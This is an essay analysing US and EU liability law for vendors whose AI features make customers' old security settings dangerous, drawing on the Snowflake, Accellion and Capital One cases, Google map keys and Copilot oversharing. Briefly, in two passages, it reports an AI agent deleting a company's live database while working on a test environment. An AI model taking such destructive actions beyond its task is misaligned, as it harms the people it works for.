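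However, insurers prefer risks that are unlikely to cause losses all at once. A fire in one city doesn't affect a house in another, but a single launch exposes all 300 customers on the same day. The insurer expects 30 claims, or $1.5 million. If attackers automate the search and reach everyone, it faces 300 claims and $15 million. It may raise its prices or exclude such events. The vendor is better placed to reduce that risk than any insurer because it controls the launch.

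### What happened when banks had to pay

Payment cards give some evidence of what happens when the company that runs a system has to pay for its misuse. Since the 1970s, US federal law has limited a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. For debit cards, the limit is $50 if the customer reports a lost card within two business days of discovering the loss, but it can rise to $500 after that. A customer who does not report fraudulent withdrawals on a statement for more than 60 days can lose the protection for later ones. The bank bears most of the risk, but the customer still has a reason to read the statement.

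In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, compared countries' rules for disputed cash-machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson wrote that banks in those three countries grew careless and later suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

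This evidence comes from four countries rather than an experiment, and their banks differed in other ways. But the spending comparison is hard to explain unless liability affected how carefully the banks used their money. A cloud customer disputing a bill is also in a similar position to the British cardholder, because the vendor holds the records that would show who used the key.

A $50 limit might not work well for cloud computing. A dishonest customer could generate thousands of dollars' worth of video, keep it and report a stolen key. Card issuers face false claims too, but honest carelessness could also cost a vendor more, because developers can make their own keys public in a way cardholders rarely do with their cards. A limit based on the customer's usual spending would partly address these problems. A shop that normally pays $44 a month might owe a few hundred dollars for an attack,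 enough to make it protect its keys without putting it out of business.

### Where experts put the responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists on who should deal with the risks of AI. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Participants rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for 24 risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

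The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly. They gave AI users at most moderate responsibility. They rated people affected by AI 2 or 3 for most risks, although they considered those people and AI users the most vulnerable. One participant said that affected people lack the power to reduce the risk.

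These ratings offer some support for asking more of vendors, but they don't settle the dispute between a vendor and its customer. The study's "AI deployer" category includes companies that put AI into products for others and organisations that use it internally, so both Microsoft and a firm that buys Copilot could belong to it. Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence. They did not ask what each precaution would cost, so an actor can score highly without being the least-cost avoider.

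Some participants disagreed with the emphasis on developers. One compared developers to knife makers, who would sell blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. A vendor that blocks a useful feature to avoid liability does much the same. Another participant, writing about privacy, argued that "responsibility should track control over exposure" and put the deployer first, because it decides what data goes into a system and who may see it. By that test, responsibility would fall on Google for the old map keys, and first on the customer for an overshared salary file.

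## When is a vendor negligent for a customer's weak settings?

The party that could have prevented a loss most cheaply doesn't automatically have to pay for it. Someone who sues in negligence, the part of the law that deals with carelessness, must prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular class of people.
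- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- Causation: the harm would probably not have happened without the carelessness, and the two are closely enough connected for the law to hold the defendant responsible.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

A vendor can contest all four if its customer chose a weak setting or never changed one. No court is known to have ruled on whether a vendor was negligent because its AI feature exposed a customer's old misconfiguration. The closest guide is a group of American lawsuits over earlier breaches, especially the thefts from Snowflake customers.

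### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. From about April to June 2024, intruders logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords and allegedly copied personal information about more than 500 million people. The customers included AT&T, Ticketmaster and the car-parts chain Advance Auto Parts. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that 165 or more organisations were affected.

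The accounts lacked multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Rossbach Law's *Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed for two AT&T customers, quotes Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that helped with the investigation. Mandiant found that a valid username and password were enough to get in. Malware had collected many of the passwords from users' computers, in some cases years earlier, and nobody had changed them since.

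The dispute did not involve AI, but the arguments on both sides are familiar. Snowflake said it had found no evidence that a flaw in its platform or a breach of it caused the thefts. On that view, its customers had left MFA off. The complaint faults AT&T for not using MFA and Snowflake for not requiring it.

Snowflake's defence is incomplete because, until July 2024, a customer's administrator had no simple way to make Snowflake's built-in MFA compulsory for all staff. Users had to sign up for it one by one. Administrators could still protect an account by sending log-ins through their company's own sign-on system, which could require MFA, or by accepting connections only from chosen networks. A careful customer could therefore have been safe, but it would have taken more work than turning on a single setting.

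### "Shared responsibility" in court

By October 2024 there were dozens of lawsuits across the United States. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, the group of federal judges that decides whether to combine similar cases, sent them to Chief Judge Brian Morris in Montana, where Snowflake has its main executive office. Snowflake objected that there had been several separate breaches, each involving a client's own log-in credentials. The panel's *Transfer Order* rejected this argument. It treated Snowflake's MFA practices as an issue common to the cases and noted "unresolved questions on the parameters" of Snowflake's shared responsibility model.

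Vendors usually cite shared responsibility in their own defence, but the claimants cited it to argue that Snowflake was jointly responsible for protecting the data. The panel didn't decide who was right, because it was only choosing a court. Its order still suggests that a vendor that publishes a shared responsibility model can expect a judge to ask what its share was.

A year later, Judge Morris refused to dismiss most of the claims. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that he found the consumers had standing, meaning an injury real enough to bring a federal case. He let parents and students from the Los Angeles school district pursue negligence and consumer-protection claims. Snowflake also largely failed to get a separate case by financial institutions dismissed. According to MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake,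 Ticketmaster move forward* (2025), the consumers' surviving claims included some under California, Montana and Massachusetts statutes.

These rulings leave open whether Snowflake was negligent. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the claimants' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The claimants must still prove those allegations, all of which Snowflake can dispute.

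The consumers alleged that the thefts would not have happened if Snowflake's clients had used MFA. This supports the consumers' case on causation, but it could also help Snowflake by drawing attention to the clients' failure to use MFA.

### The case in late 2026

Two of Snowflake's customers have settled claims over the data breach, Advance Auto for $10 million and the retailer Neiman Marcus for $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). In December 2025 Judge Morris permanently dismissed the Advance Auto claimants' case against Snowflake at both sides' request. He dismissed the Neiman Marcus claimants' case against Snowflake the same day. The US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) calls the Advance Auto claimants "Releasing Parties",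 which suggests that they had given up their claims against Snowflake as part of a settlement.

In October 2026 a Texas judge gave final approval to a much larger AT&T settlement of $177 million, according to Law360's *AT&T Users' Attys Score $59M, $177M Data Breach Deal OK'd*. The settlement covers two breaches, and only $28 million is for the theft from AT&T's Snowflake account.

The remaining cases were still at the pretrial stage. In July, Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL* reported that Judge Morris had ordered Ticketmaster to hand over material about its breach investigation and security spending. He also fined it $5,000 for "discovery abuses" (misconduct in the exchange of evidence). In November the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that LendingTree, another Snowflake customer, could not force its users into private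 arbitration. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* explains that users had never agreed to the terms because of how the company's websites were designed.

More than two years after the thefts, no court had decided whether Snowflake was negligent. The known payments so far have come from its customers, but that is weak evidence about fault. A retailer may settle to keep its shoppers happy, while Snowflake has a stronger reason to avoid a precedent that would affect its whole business.

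### Who is owed a duty?

Negligence law doesn't require everyone to protect everyone else. A passer-by who sees an open door has no duty to close it. Courts are more willing to find a duty when the defendant created the danger or had a special relationship with the person harmed.

A California case against Accellion shows how a vendor can have such a relationship with people it has never dealt with. Accellion sold software for transferring files securely, and people whose personal information passed through it sued after intruders exploited flaws in the software. Accellion argued that it owed them no duty. In October 2024 a federal judge refused, for the second time, to dismiss the negligence claim. The legal blog Inside Class Actions describes the four factors he considered:

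- Dependence: the claimants relied on Accellion to keep their data safe and could not have protected themselves "through their own vigilance".
- Control: Accellion controlled the software.
- Limits: the duty covered only people whose data went through the software, even if it would be hard to identify them all.
- Benefit: Accellion made money by supplying the software.

Three of these factors would also favour the people suing Snowflake. An AT&T subscriber could not have switched on MFA for AT&T, Snowflake earned fees for storing the data, and the group is limited, though very large. Control is harder to show, because Snowflake ran the log-in system and chose its defaults, but AT&T decided who had an account and how they signed in. The colleague in the payroll example would have similar difficulty suing the AI assistant's vendor, because the firm controlled the sharing setting.

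American states also disagree about whether there is any duty to protect personal data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had stolen data on about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania health system and used some of it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer owed its employees a duty because it had created the risk by collecting their data and storing it on an internet-connected computer without adequate security. In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), a Georgia state employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet of personal details to about 1,000 people, and Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty in Georgia law to protect the information. The Georgia accident is more like an overshared salary file than the Pennsylvania theft is.

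Both defendants had collected the data themselves. A vendor is one step further from the people harmed, but that doesn't always defeat a claim. In 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania let most of a case over stolen patient data proceed against Allegheny Health System and its technology vendor, according to Law360's *Data Breach Case Against Allegheny Health Mostly Advances*.

In England, an affected person would probably have a stronger claim under data protection law than in negligence. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court dismissed a negligence claim over a cyberattack on a retailer. The judge saw no need for a separate duty of care where data protection legislation already applied, and held that distress alone was not enough damage for a negligence claim.

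### Bad software or a bad setting

Accellion's position was weaker than Snowflake's in one important way, because the flaws were in its own product. The same was true of Progress Software, which makes the file-transfer program MOVEit. In May 2023 criminals began using a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit to steal data from organisations around the world. No fix was available for those organisations to install when the attacks began. In July 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts let negligence claims against Progress go forward.

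The 2019 theft from Capital One, an American bank that kept its data on Amazon's cloud, is closer to the problem of customer settings. The intruder, a former Amazon engineer, got in through a firewall the bank had misconfigured. She used it to reach an internal Amazon service that gives each rented server temporary credentials. The bank had given those credentials far too much access, so she could copy the records of about 100 million people in the United States.

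Amazon could say that its service had worked as designed and that Capital One had made both mistakes. But the design also helped the intruder, because the service gave credentials to any request that seemed to come from the server. In November 2019 Amazon released a version that is much harder to exploit, though customers had to opt in.

In September 2020 a federal judge in Virginia allowed negligence claims to proceed against both Amazon and Capital One. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million in a settlement that also ended the claims against Amazon. The court never decided whether Amazon had been negligent, so the case does not settle whether a vendor is liable for a customer's misconfiguration. The banking regulator publicly blamed the customer, fining Capital One $80 million.

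| Case | How intruders got in | Who could have prevented it | What happened to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | Flaws in the vendor's software | Vendor | Negligence claim survived a motion to dismiss |
| MOVEit | Flaw in the vendor's software | Vendor | Negligence claims survived a motion to dismiss |
| Capital One | Customer's firewall and broad permissions | Mainly the customer; Amazon could have made it harder | Negligence claims survived a motion to dismiss, then ended in a settlement |
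| Snowflake | Stolen passwords on accounts without MFA | Either | Negligence claims survived motions to dismiss; some cases continue |

Judges let claims proceed in all four cases, so a customer's bad setting doesn't guarantee that the vendor can end a case early. The setting may matter much more at trial, where a jury can compare what each side did.

### When is a weak default careless?

A vendor breaches its duty if it fails to take a precaution that a reasonable company would. Judges and juries often use reasoning close to the Hand formula, and they also look at what similar companies do.

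Other vendors besides Snowflake also left MFA to their customers, but common practice is only a partial defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners responsible, writing that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new and available devices.

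By 2024 some large software companies were already doing more than Snowflake to get customers to use MFA. Microsoft began turning on basic security settings, including MFA, for new business customers in 2019, and Salesforce began requiring MFA in 2022. These examples show that a stronger default was practical for companies with many business customers.

Snowflake has reasonable answers. Many of its customers were large companies with their own security departments. Programs as well as people log in to Snowflake, and a program can't answer a phone prompt, so suddenly requiring MFA for every account would have stopped legitimate work. This is a good argument against imposing MFA everywhere overnight, but a weaker one against making it the default for people with new accounts, as Snowflake did in October 2024. In December it announced a plan to phase out password-only log-ins on existing accounts.

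### Why a later fix may not count

American courts generally can't treat Snowflake's change of default as an admission, though it will look like one to many readers. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a step after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, claimants can't use that step to prove negligence. The rule exists so that companies don't put off repairs for fear of helping the other side in court.

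Claimants may use a later fix for some other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. Snowflake could prevent that use by conceding that default MFA was feasible and arguing that it was unnecessary. Claimants can also rely on what Microsoft and Salesforce did earlier, because the rule doesn't exclude evidence of other companies' previous practices.

The timing could matter in a case over Google's map keys. Suppose Lúcio, whose family's tyre shop lost about $14,000 on 10 June 2026, brought a negligence claim in a US federal court. He generally couldn't use Google's 19 June block on all unrestricted keys to prove negligence. But Google had classified the problem as a bug in December 2025 and begun blocking dormant keys on 7 May. Rule 407 wouldn't exclude evidence of those steps, because both came before his loss. A customer whose key was stolen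 in November 2025 would be in a worse position, because all these steps came later.

### Thieves and other causes

Claimants must show that the loss would probably not have happened if the vendor had taken more care. A claimant who argues that Snowflake should have turned MFA on by default must show that the customer would have left it on. Snowflake might reply that a customer with old software would have turned it off within a week. A claimant who argues that Snowflake should have made MFA compulsory avoids this problem, but will find it harder to prove breach because that would have disrupted more customers.

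Causation is simpler for the map keys. If Gemini had refused keys made for maps, nobody could have used Lúcio's old key to make nearly 600,000 Gemini requests.

Causation may also be simple to prove when an AI assistant finds a salary file. In the earlier example, an employee who found the file through the assistant would almost certainly not have come across it by browsing. The firm's sharing setting was just as necessary to the result, but a loss can have more than one legal cause.

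Vendors will also argue that the thief caused the harm. The law sometimes treats a third party's crime as an intervening cause, which breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife usually isn't responsible if the buyer later stabs someone.

This defence is weaker when the crime is what the precaution was meant to prevent. MFA is meant to stop someone who has stolen a password, so Snowflake would have difficulty arguing that such a theft was unforeseeable. The court in *Dittman* rejected a similar argument from the employer. Google would have the same difficulty with stolen keys, at least once it knew that strangers could copy them from public websites and use them for Gemini.

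### Losses that negligence law doesn't cover

The economic loss rule may be the largest obstacle for customers. In its usual form, it bars negligence claims for financial loss without personal injury or property damage. Courts apply it mainly because companies that have a contract can decide in advance who will bear such losses, and because a single mistake can cost strangers money with no obvious limit.

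This rule applies to a small business with a $14,000 Gemini bill because the business has lost only money and has a contract with Google about charges. A judge would probably tell it to rely on the contract, even though the contract favours Google. PocketOS, the car-rental software company that lost its live database, might argue that the deletion damaged its property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

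Affected people have a better chance of avoiding the rule because they could never negotiate. The Pennsylvania court let the claims in *Dittman* proceed even though the losses were financial, because the employer's duty didn't come from a contract. Other states apply the rule more strictly.

Even without that rule, claimants need a loss they can prove. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists or criminals. The US Supreme Court held that people whose files the agency had never sent to anyone could not sue for damages in federal court. By the same logic, an employee whose salary was stored in an open folder but never read by anyone unauthorized would struggle to bring a federal claim, however bad the setting was.

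Even someone whose data was stolen may be unable to prove much loss. In the Accellion case, the judge certified the claimants as a class but allowed them to seek only nominal damages, a token sum. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that in July 2026 he refused to change this, despite evidence from a new damages expert. Accellion may end up paying the claimants almost nothing, even though it lost two arguments about whether it owed them a duty.

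### When the customer was careless too

Suppose a customer loses $1 million after an intruder exploits a weak setting. The customer sues the vendor and gets past the contract's liability cap and the economic loss rule. A jury finds the vendor 30% at fault for a poor default and the customer 70% at fault for ignoring several warnings.

American states differ on how much a customer who was partly at fault can recover. California and New York use pure comparative fault, which lets the customer recover the vendor's share of the damages. Most states use a modified rule that bars recovery if the customer was mostly at fault. A few, including Virginia and Maryland, generally keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a customer who was at fault at all recovers nothing.

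| Vendor's share of fault | Pure comparative fault | Barred if mostly at fault | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $900,000 | $0 |

Under the modified rule, a small change in the jury's view can greatly change how much the customer recovers. If the vendor's share of fault rises from 45% to 55%, the customer's recovery rises from nothing to $550,000. Both sides therefore have good reason to argue over details such as who received a warning email and whether it was clear enough to understand.

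The rule matters most to customers who had a fair chance to correct the setting. An administrator who read Microsoft's advice about oversharing but left a salary folder open to all staff could easily be more than half at fault. Danan, who says he followed Google's guidance when he put his map key on a public page, would have a much smaller share of the fault. A jury could still blame him for not restricting the key, but it would have to weigh that against what Google had told him.

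### Claims by people who made no mistake

The rules work differently for affected people. Suppose the same breach costs 20,000 of the customer's users $50 each, again $1 million in total. The users did nothing wrong, so they have no fault that could reduce or bar their claims, and the customer's 70% share of the fault isn't attributed to them. They also never accepted the vendor's liability cap.

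How much the users could collect from the vendor depends on whether the state uses joint or several liability. Under joint liability, the users can recover the full $1 million from the vendor, which can then try to recover $700,000 from the customer. Under several liability, the vendor pays only its $300,000 share, and the users must collect the other $700,000 from the customer. If the customer is a small company that has since gone bankrupt, the users lose that money.

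Some states also let the jury assign a share of fault to the intruder. If it assigns 50% of a $1 million loss to the intruder, 35% to the customer and 15% to the vendor, several liability reduces the vendor's payment to $150,000. The users are unlikely to collect the intruder's $500,000. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to ask for this division, and the users can be expected to oppose it strongly because the duty was meant to protect them from intruders.

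Individual users rarely sue over $50, so they depend on class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Vendors and customers often try to prevent class actions by requiring users to go to private arbitration one at a time. Grande (2025), in *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*, reports that Judge Morris refused several requests to dismiss the claims or force them into arbitration.

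A customer may recover nothing because of its contract with the vendor and its own mistakes. Neither limits a third party's claim, but the third party usually has a much smaller loss and may find it harder to prove that the vendor owed it a duty at all.

### Does launching an AI feature create a duty?

Courts generally impose a duty more readily on people who create a risk than on those who fail to remove one, and the decision in *Dittman* depended on the employer having created the danger. A vendor with a weak default can argue that it merely failed to stop somebody else's mistake. That argument is harder to make after the vendor launches a feature that makes the mistake more dangerous, because launching the feature is an act, and the vendor has a chance to check beforehand which old settings it will affect.

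This reasoning fits the Google keys well, because Google decided which keys Gemini would accept. Google may not have thought about the consequences in 2023, but negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and Google had told developers to publish the keys. If Google failed to warn the keys' owners after classifying the problem as a bug, that failure would be easier to criticise than the original design.

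However, most of the known losses from the keys are bills, and the economic loss rule and the contract make it hard to claim for those. People whose private files were exposed through the keys would have stronger claims. They could include users of ELSA Speak, whose audio recordings CloudSEK's researchers could open. They would still have to show that someone had misused their data and that they had suffered a loss.

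Copilot is a harder case for claimants because Microsoft's published warnings about oversharing help it show that it took care. Microsoft also acted when it launched the tool, however, and the warnings show that it foresaw the harm.

The employee whose salary appears in an answer never saw those warnings. A company can satisfy its duty to others by warning an intermediary if it could reasonably expect the intermediary to act on the warning. Microsoft can argue that an employer is the obvious party to warn, since only the employer can decide who should see the file. A claimant could reply with Syskit's finding that most organisations with AI agents had not completed a permission review. Relying on a warning alone is less reasonable if the vendor knows that most of its customers ignore it.

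The claimant would also need to name a precaution that Microsoft should have taken. It could be to keep files that are open to the whole organisation out of Copilot's answers until an administrator approves them. That would protect the payroll sheet, but it would also hide the holiday calendar and the expenses policy, which staff use the assistant to find. A narrower precaution, such as holding back files that appear to contain salaries or medical details, would hide fewer useful files and be easier to defend as reasonable.

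A duty based on launching a feature could become too broad. Almost any improvement to a search tool makes some private file easier to find, and vendors might delay useful features if each one exposed them to claims from millions of strangers. Courts can limit the duty by requiring only modest steps, such as checking before launch which existing settings the feature will make riskier and telling the customers who have them.

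When an AI agent itself causes the harm, the vendor may also be unable to blame an intervening crime. No thief was involved when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. The agent's vendor could still blame the customer's token and the hosting company's interface, but it would have to explain why its product deleted a live database while working on a test environment.

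## Can the AI feature be a defective product?

Product liability differs from negligence in that a court judges the product rather than the vendor's conduct. A company that sells a defective product can therefore sometimes be liable even though it took every reasonable precaution. This could help people harmed by an AI feature, who rarely know what its designers did before launch. But product liability law developed around physical injuries, such as those from exploding bottles, while most of the losses from AI features and old settings are bills and disclosed secrets. In both the United States and the European Union, the type of loss is often a bigger obstacle than proving a defect.

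### Three kinds of defect

American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't binding, and each state decides which parts to follow. Section 2 describes three kinds of defect:

- Manufacturing defect: the product departs from its intended design. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care.
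- Design defect: a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and without it the product is not reasonably safe.
- Warning defect: reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and without them the product is not reasonably safe.

Only the rule on manufacturing defects is fully independent of fault. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, gives the usual reasons for it. The rule gives makers more reason to invest in safety, makes prices reflect the cost of defects, and doesn't require injured people to prove what went wrong inside a factory.

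In design and warning cases, courts weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, much as they do in negligence. Minnesota's model jury instructions are the same for both kinds of claim. In some states, however, the court in a defect claim assumes the maker knew of the danger, whereas a claimant in negligence has to prove that the maker knew or should have known. This assumption could help a claimant who can't find out what Google's engineers thought in 2023, when Gemini began to accept map keys.

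The fault that let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails fits the definition of a manufacturing defect quite well, since Microsoft conceded that it had not intended this behaviour. A court might still call it a design defect, because the fault was in shared code rather than in a single copy.

In the case of the map keys, a claimant could easily name an alternative design, in which Gemini refused every key that its owner had not created for use with Gemini. A claimant against Microsoft would find this harder, because a version of Copilot that hid widely shared files would also hide many that staff need.

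The requirement to propose an alternative design is the Restatement's most controversial feature, according to *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2015). New Hampshire's Supreme Court rejected it in 2001 because it could be an insurmountable obstacle for injured people, as the federal district court in New Hampshire explained in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). Minnesota doesn't always require an alternative either, but its Supreme Court has observed that successful claimants almost always offer one.

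### Designing for crashes

Like a car crash, a customer's misconfiguration is something the manufacturer may not have caused but could have expected. The Eighth Circuit's *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968) is the leading case against American carmakers' former argument that they owed nothing for injuries in crashes they had not caused.

In February 1964 Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in Michigan while driving a borrowed Chevrolet Corvair. The car had a solid steering shaft that ran from just ahead of the front tyres to a point in front of the driver. The impact drove the steering mechanism back into Larsen's head. He said that the design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision.

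General Motors (GM) replied that a car's intended use did not include collisions. The trial judge agreed and ruled for the company without a trial. Another federal appeals court had accepted the same argument two years earlier, in *Evans v. General Motors*.

The Eighth Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that people can't use cars as intended without some risk of a crash, and cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. Because collisions were "clearly foreseeable", GM had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they caused.

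GM did not have to build an accident-proof car, or "one that floats on water", and it would be liable only for the harm its design added to what the crash would have caused anyway. The court assumed for the purposes of the appeal that the design was defective. It based the duty on negligence and left strict liability to the states. Most American courts later followed *Larsen*, and the court that had decided *Evans* overruled that decision in 1977.

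Lawyers call the resulting doctrine crashworthiness. Section 16 of the Restatement applies it to defective products and makes the seller liable for all the harm if the evidence doesn't show how much the defect added.

The same approach could separate the effect of an AI feature from that of the customer's old mistake. Suppose a thief could have run up $600 in map charges on a public key, but runs up $14,000 once the key also opens an AI service. The feature added $13,400. In the earlier example of the salary file, the expected number of viewers rose from 0.05 a year to 10, so the assistant accounts for 99.5% of them. These calculations only divide the harm, and the claimant would still have to prove a defect and a kind of loss that the law covers.

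### Is a misconfiguration like a crash?

The best argument for the comparison is that vendors expect misconfigurations, as Microsoft's warnings about oversharing show. A vendor also has more influence over its customers' mistakes than GM had over other drivers, because it chooses the default settings and designs the menus.

The comparison suits Copilot better than the map keys. A salary file that 5,000 people could open was already a hazard, and Copilot made it worse. But the keys gave access to little of value until Google made them work for Gemini. Google is more like a carmaker whose brake update causes the crash, and a claimant could bring an ordinary design claim without relying on *Larsen*.

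Vendors can object that the danger was obvious. In *Evans*, the court said that a maker need not make a car safer where everyone can see the danger. A clerk who shares a file with "everyone in the organisation" should expect that everyone there can open it. The Eighth Circuit also accepted that nobody has to warn users that "knives cut, axes split, dynamite explodes", but it held that makers must disclose hidden dangers.

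The clerk could see who was allowed to open the file, but could not have known in 2021 that an assistant would later find it for them. Similarly, a customer who looked at the web page where an old map key appeared could not tell from it that the key could now do more. Even an obvious danger no longer always defeats a claim. Minnesota's Supreme Court held in 1976 that it could, but reversed itself six years later, and the Restatement treats it as one factor among several.

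A customer's expertise is a better reason to limit the duty. In a 1997 case that Steenson describes, the University of Minnesota sued over property damage from a fire in a grain dryer. The university had bought such dryers for 30 years and had consulted a specialist before buying this one, so a federal appeals court treated it as a merchant in that kind of goods. Under a Minnesota statute, this ruled out a claim in tort, the part of the law that covers negligence and defective products, so the university had to rely on its contract. One judge dissented.

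A bank with its own cloud engineers has similar expertise, but a family tyre shop doesn't, and neither does someone who chose Lovable because it required no programming. An affected employee may know a lot about computers and still have no control over the firm's settings.

Customers can also correct their settings, whereas a careful driver may be unable to avoid a collision. Under section 17 of the Restatement, a claimant's carelessness does not rule out the claim, but it may reduce the damages according to the state's usual rules on comparative fault.

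Some courts have made exceptions to such reductions, refusing to blame buyers for failing to discover a defect or for making the mistake that a missing safety feature should have guarded against. PocketOS could use the second exception against Railway, whose interface deleted PocketOS's database without asking for confirmation, because confirmations are meant to catch careless commands. The Restatement rejects these exceptions and lets the jury weigh every kind of carelessness.

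The comparison supports a vendor's duty to plan for common misconfigurations, particularly when the person harmed did not make them. It gives much less support to a large company that knew about a bad setting and wants the vendor to pay for the resulting harm.

### Warnings after the sale

A warning at the time of sale can't describe a danger that arises five years later. Section 10 of the Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. Four conditions must hold:

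- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

*Jenks* shows how a court applies these conditions. In July 2006 Roderick Jenks fell from the back of a golf car at a New Hampshire racetrack and was seriously injured. The manufacturer, Textron, had put a warning on the dashboard, where a passenger on the back would not see it. In 2003 a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron began doing so in 2008.

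The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted that the state's highest court would accept section 10, and it let the claimants present their evidence at trial. Textron argued that people at the track already knew the danger. The judge replied that the test is what a reasonable seller would have assumed, not what the victim knew. He noted evidence that Textron knew which dealer owned the car and could easily have identified whom to warn.

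Cloud vendors can meet most of these conditions more easily than Textron could. They have their customers' email addresses, they can often see which settings a new feature affects, and emailing customers costs very little. But section 10 covers only harm to people or property, so it would probably not help a customer whose only loss is a bill.

The section also assumes that the seller has learned of a danger in something it no longer controls, but a vendor that launches an AI feature has changed the product itself. A claimant could reasonably argue that each release is a new supply of the product, so the ordinary duty to warn at the time of supply applies again.

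### What would an adequate warning tell the customer?

Vendors already publish many warnings, and adding more would not necessarily help. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out that warnings cost so little that leaving one out can often look careless, but that too many can confuse people or teach them to ignore all warnings. Henderson and Twerski, the law professors who drafted the Restatement, have suggested making these disputes more concrete by requiring the claimant to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. The court could then consider whether those words would have prevented the harm.

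For Lúcio's tyre shop, the alternative notice might have read: "The key you made for Maps in 2021 can now run Gemini at your expense. Anyone who visits your website can copy it. Limit it to Maps here." This specifies the setting, the change, the possible loss and the remedy, all of which are missing from a general notice advising customers to review their API keys.

Timing and delivery matter as much as the wording. The message should arrive before the change takes effect and go to someone who can alter the setting. If it appears only in the vendor's documentation, it has the same weakness as Textron's dashboard sticker. The administrator may have left the company, so the vendor has to decide what happens if nobody replies. For an old map key, the safest choice is to block its access to Gemini until its owner agrees.

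A precise warning is harder to write for Copilot, because Microsoft doesn't know which files customers shared by mistake. It could still tell an administrator that 5,000 people can open a file that appears to contain salaries, and that Copilot will use the file in its answers starting the following Monday. The administrator could then decide in a minute whether that access was intended. But if the administrator ignored the warning, it wouldn't help the employees whose salaries are in the file, which is one reason to prefer a safer design where a vendor can build one.

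### Do US courts treat software as a product?

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property. Other things can qualify if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way, but services don't. Most courts have also refused to hold sellers strictly liable for the information in a book, partly to protect free speech. An AI assistant raises these difficulties because customers usually use it through a subscription and it produces words.

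Minnesota courts classify a mixed transaction of goods and services by its main purpose. In a 1987 case about a contract to restore a creamery's well, the new pump accounted for $8,329 of a $34,573 bill, and the state's Supreme Court treated the contract as one for services. A vendor could argue that its customers likewise pay for continuous access and maintenance. But every Copilot subscriber gets the same standard software, which looks more like a mass-produced product than the repair of one creamery's well.

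Recent cases have focused on what the software does. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to a chatbot and killed himself. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

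The litigation over young people's use of social media has divided judges. In 2023 a federal judge in California decided feature by feature whether the platforms were enough like products for product liability law to apply. A state judge in Los Angeles rejected the product liability claims that year but allowed negligence claims. In March 2026 a jury in the Los Angeles litigation found Meta and YouTube negligent. Claimants can therefore win a case about software design without persuading a court that software is a product.

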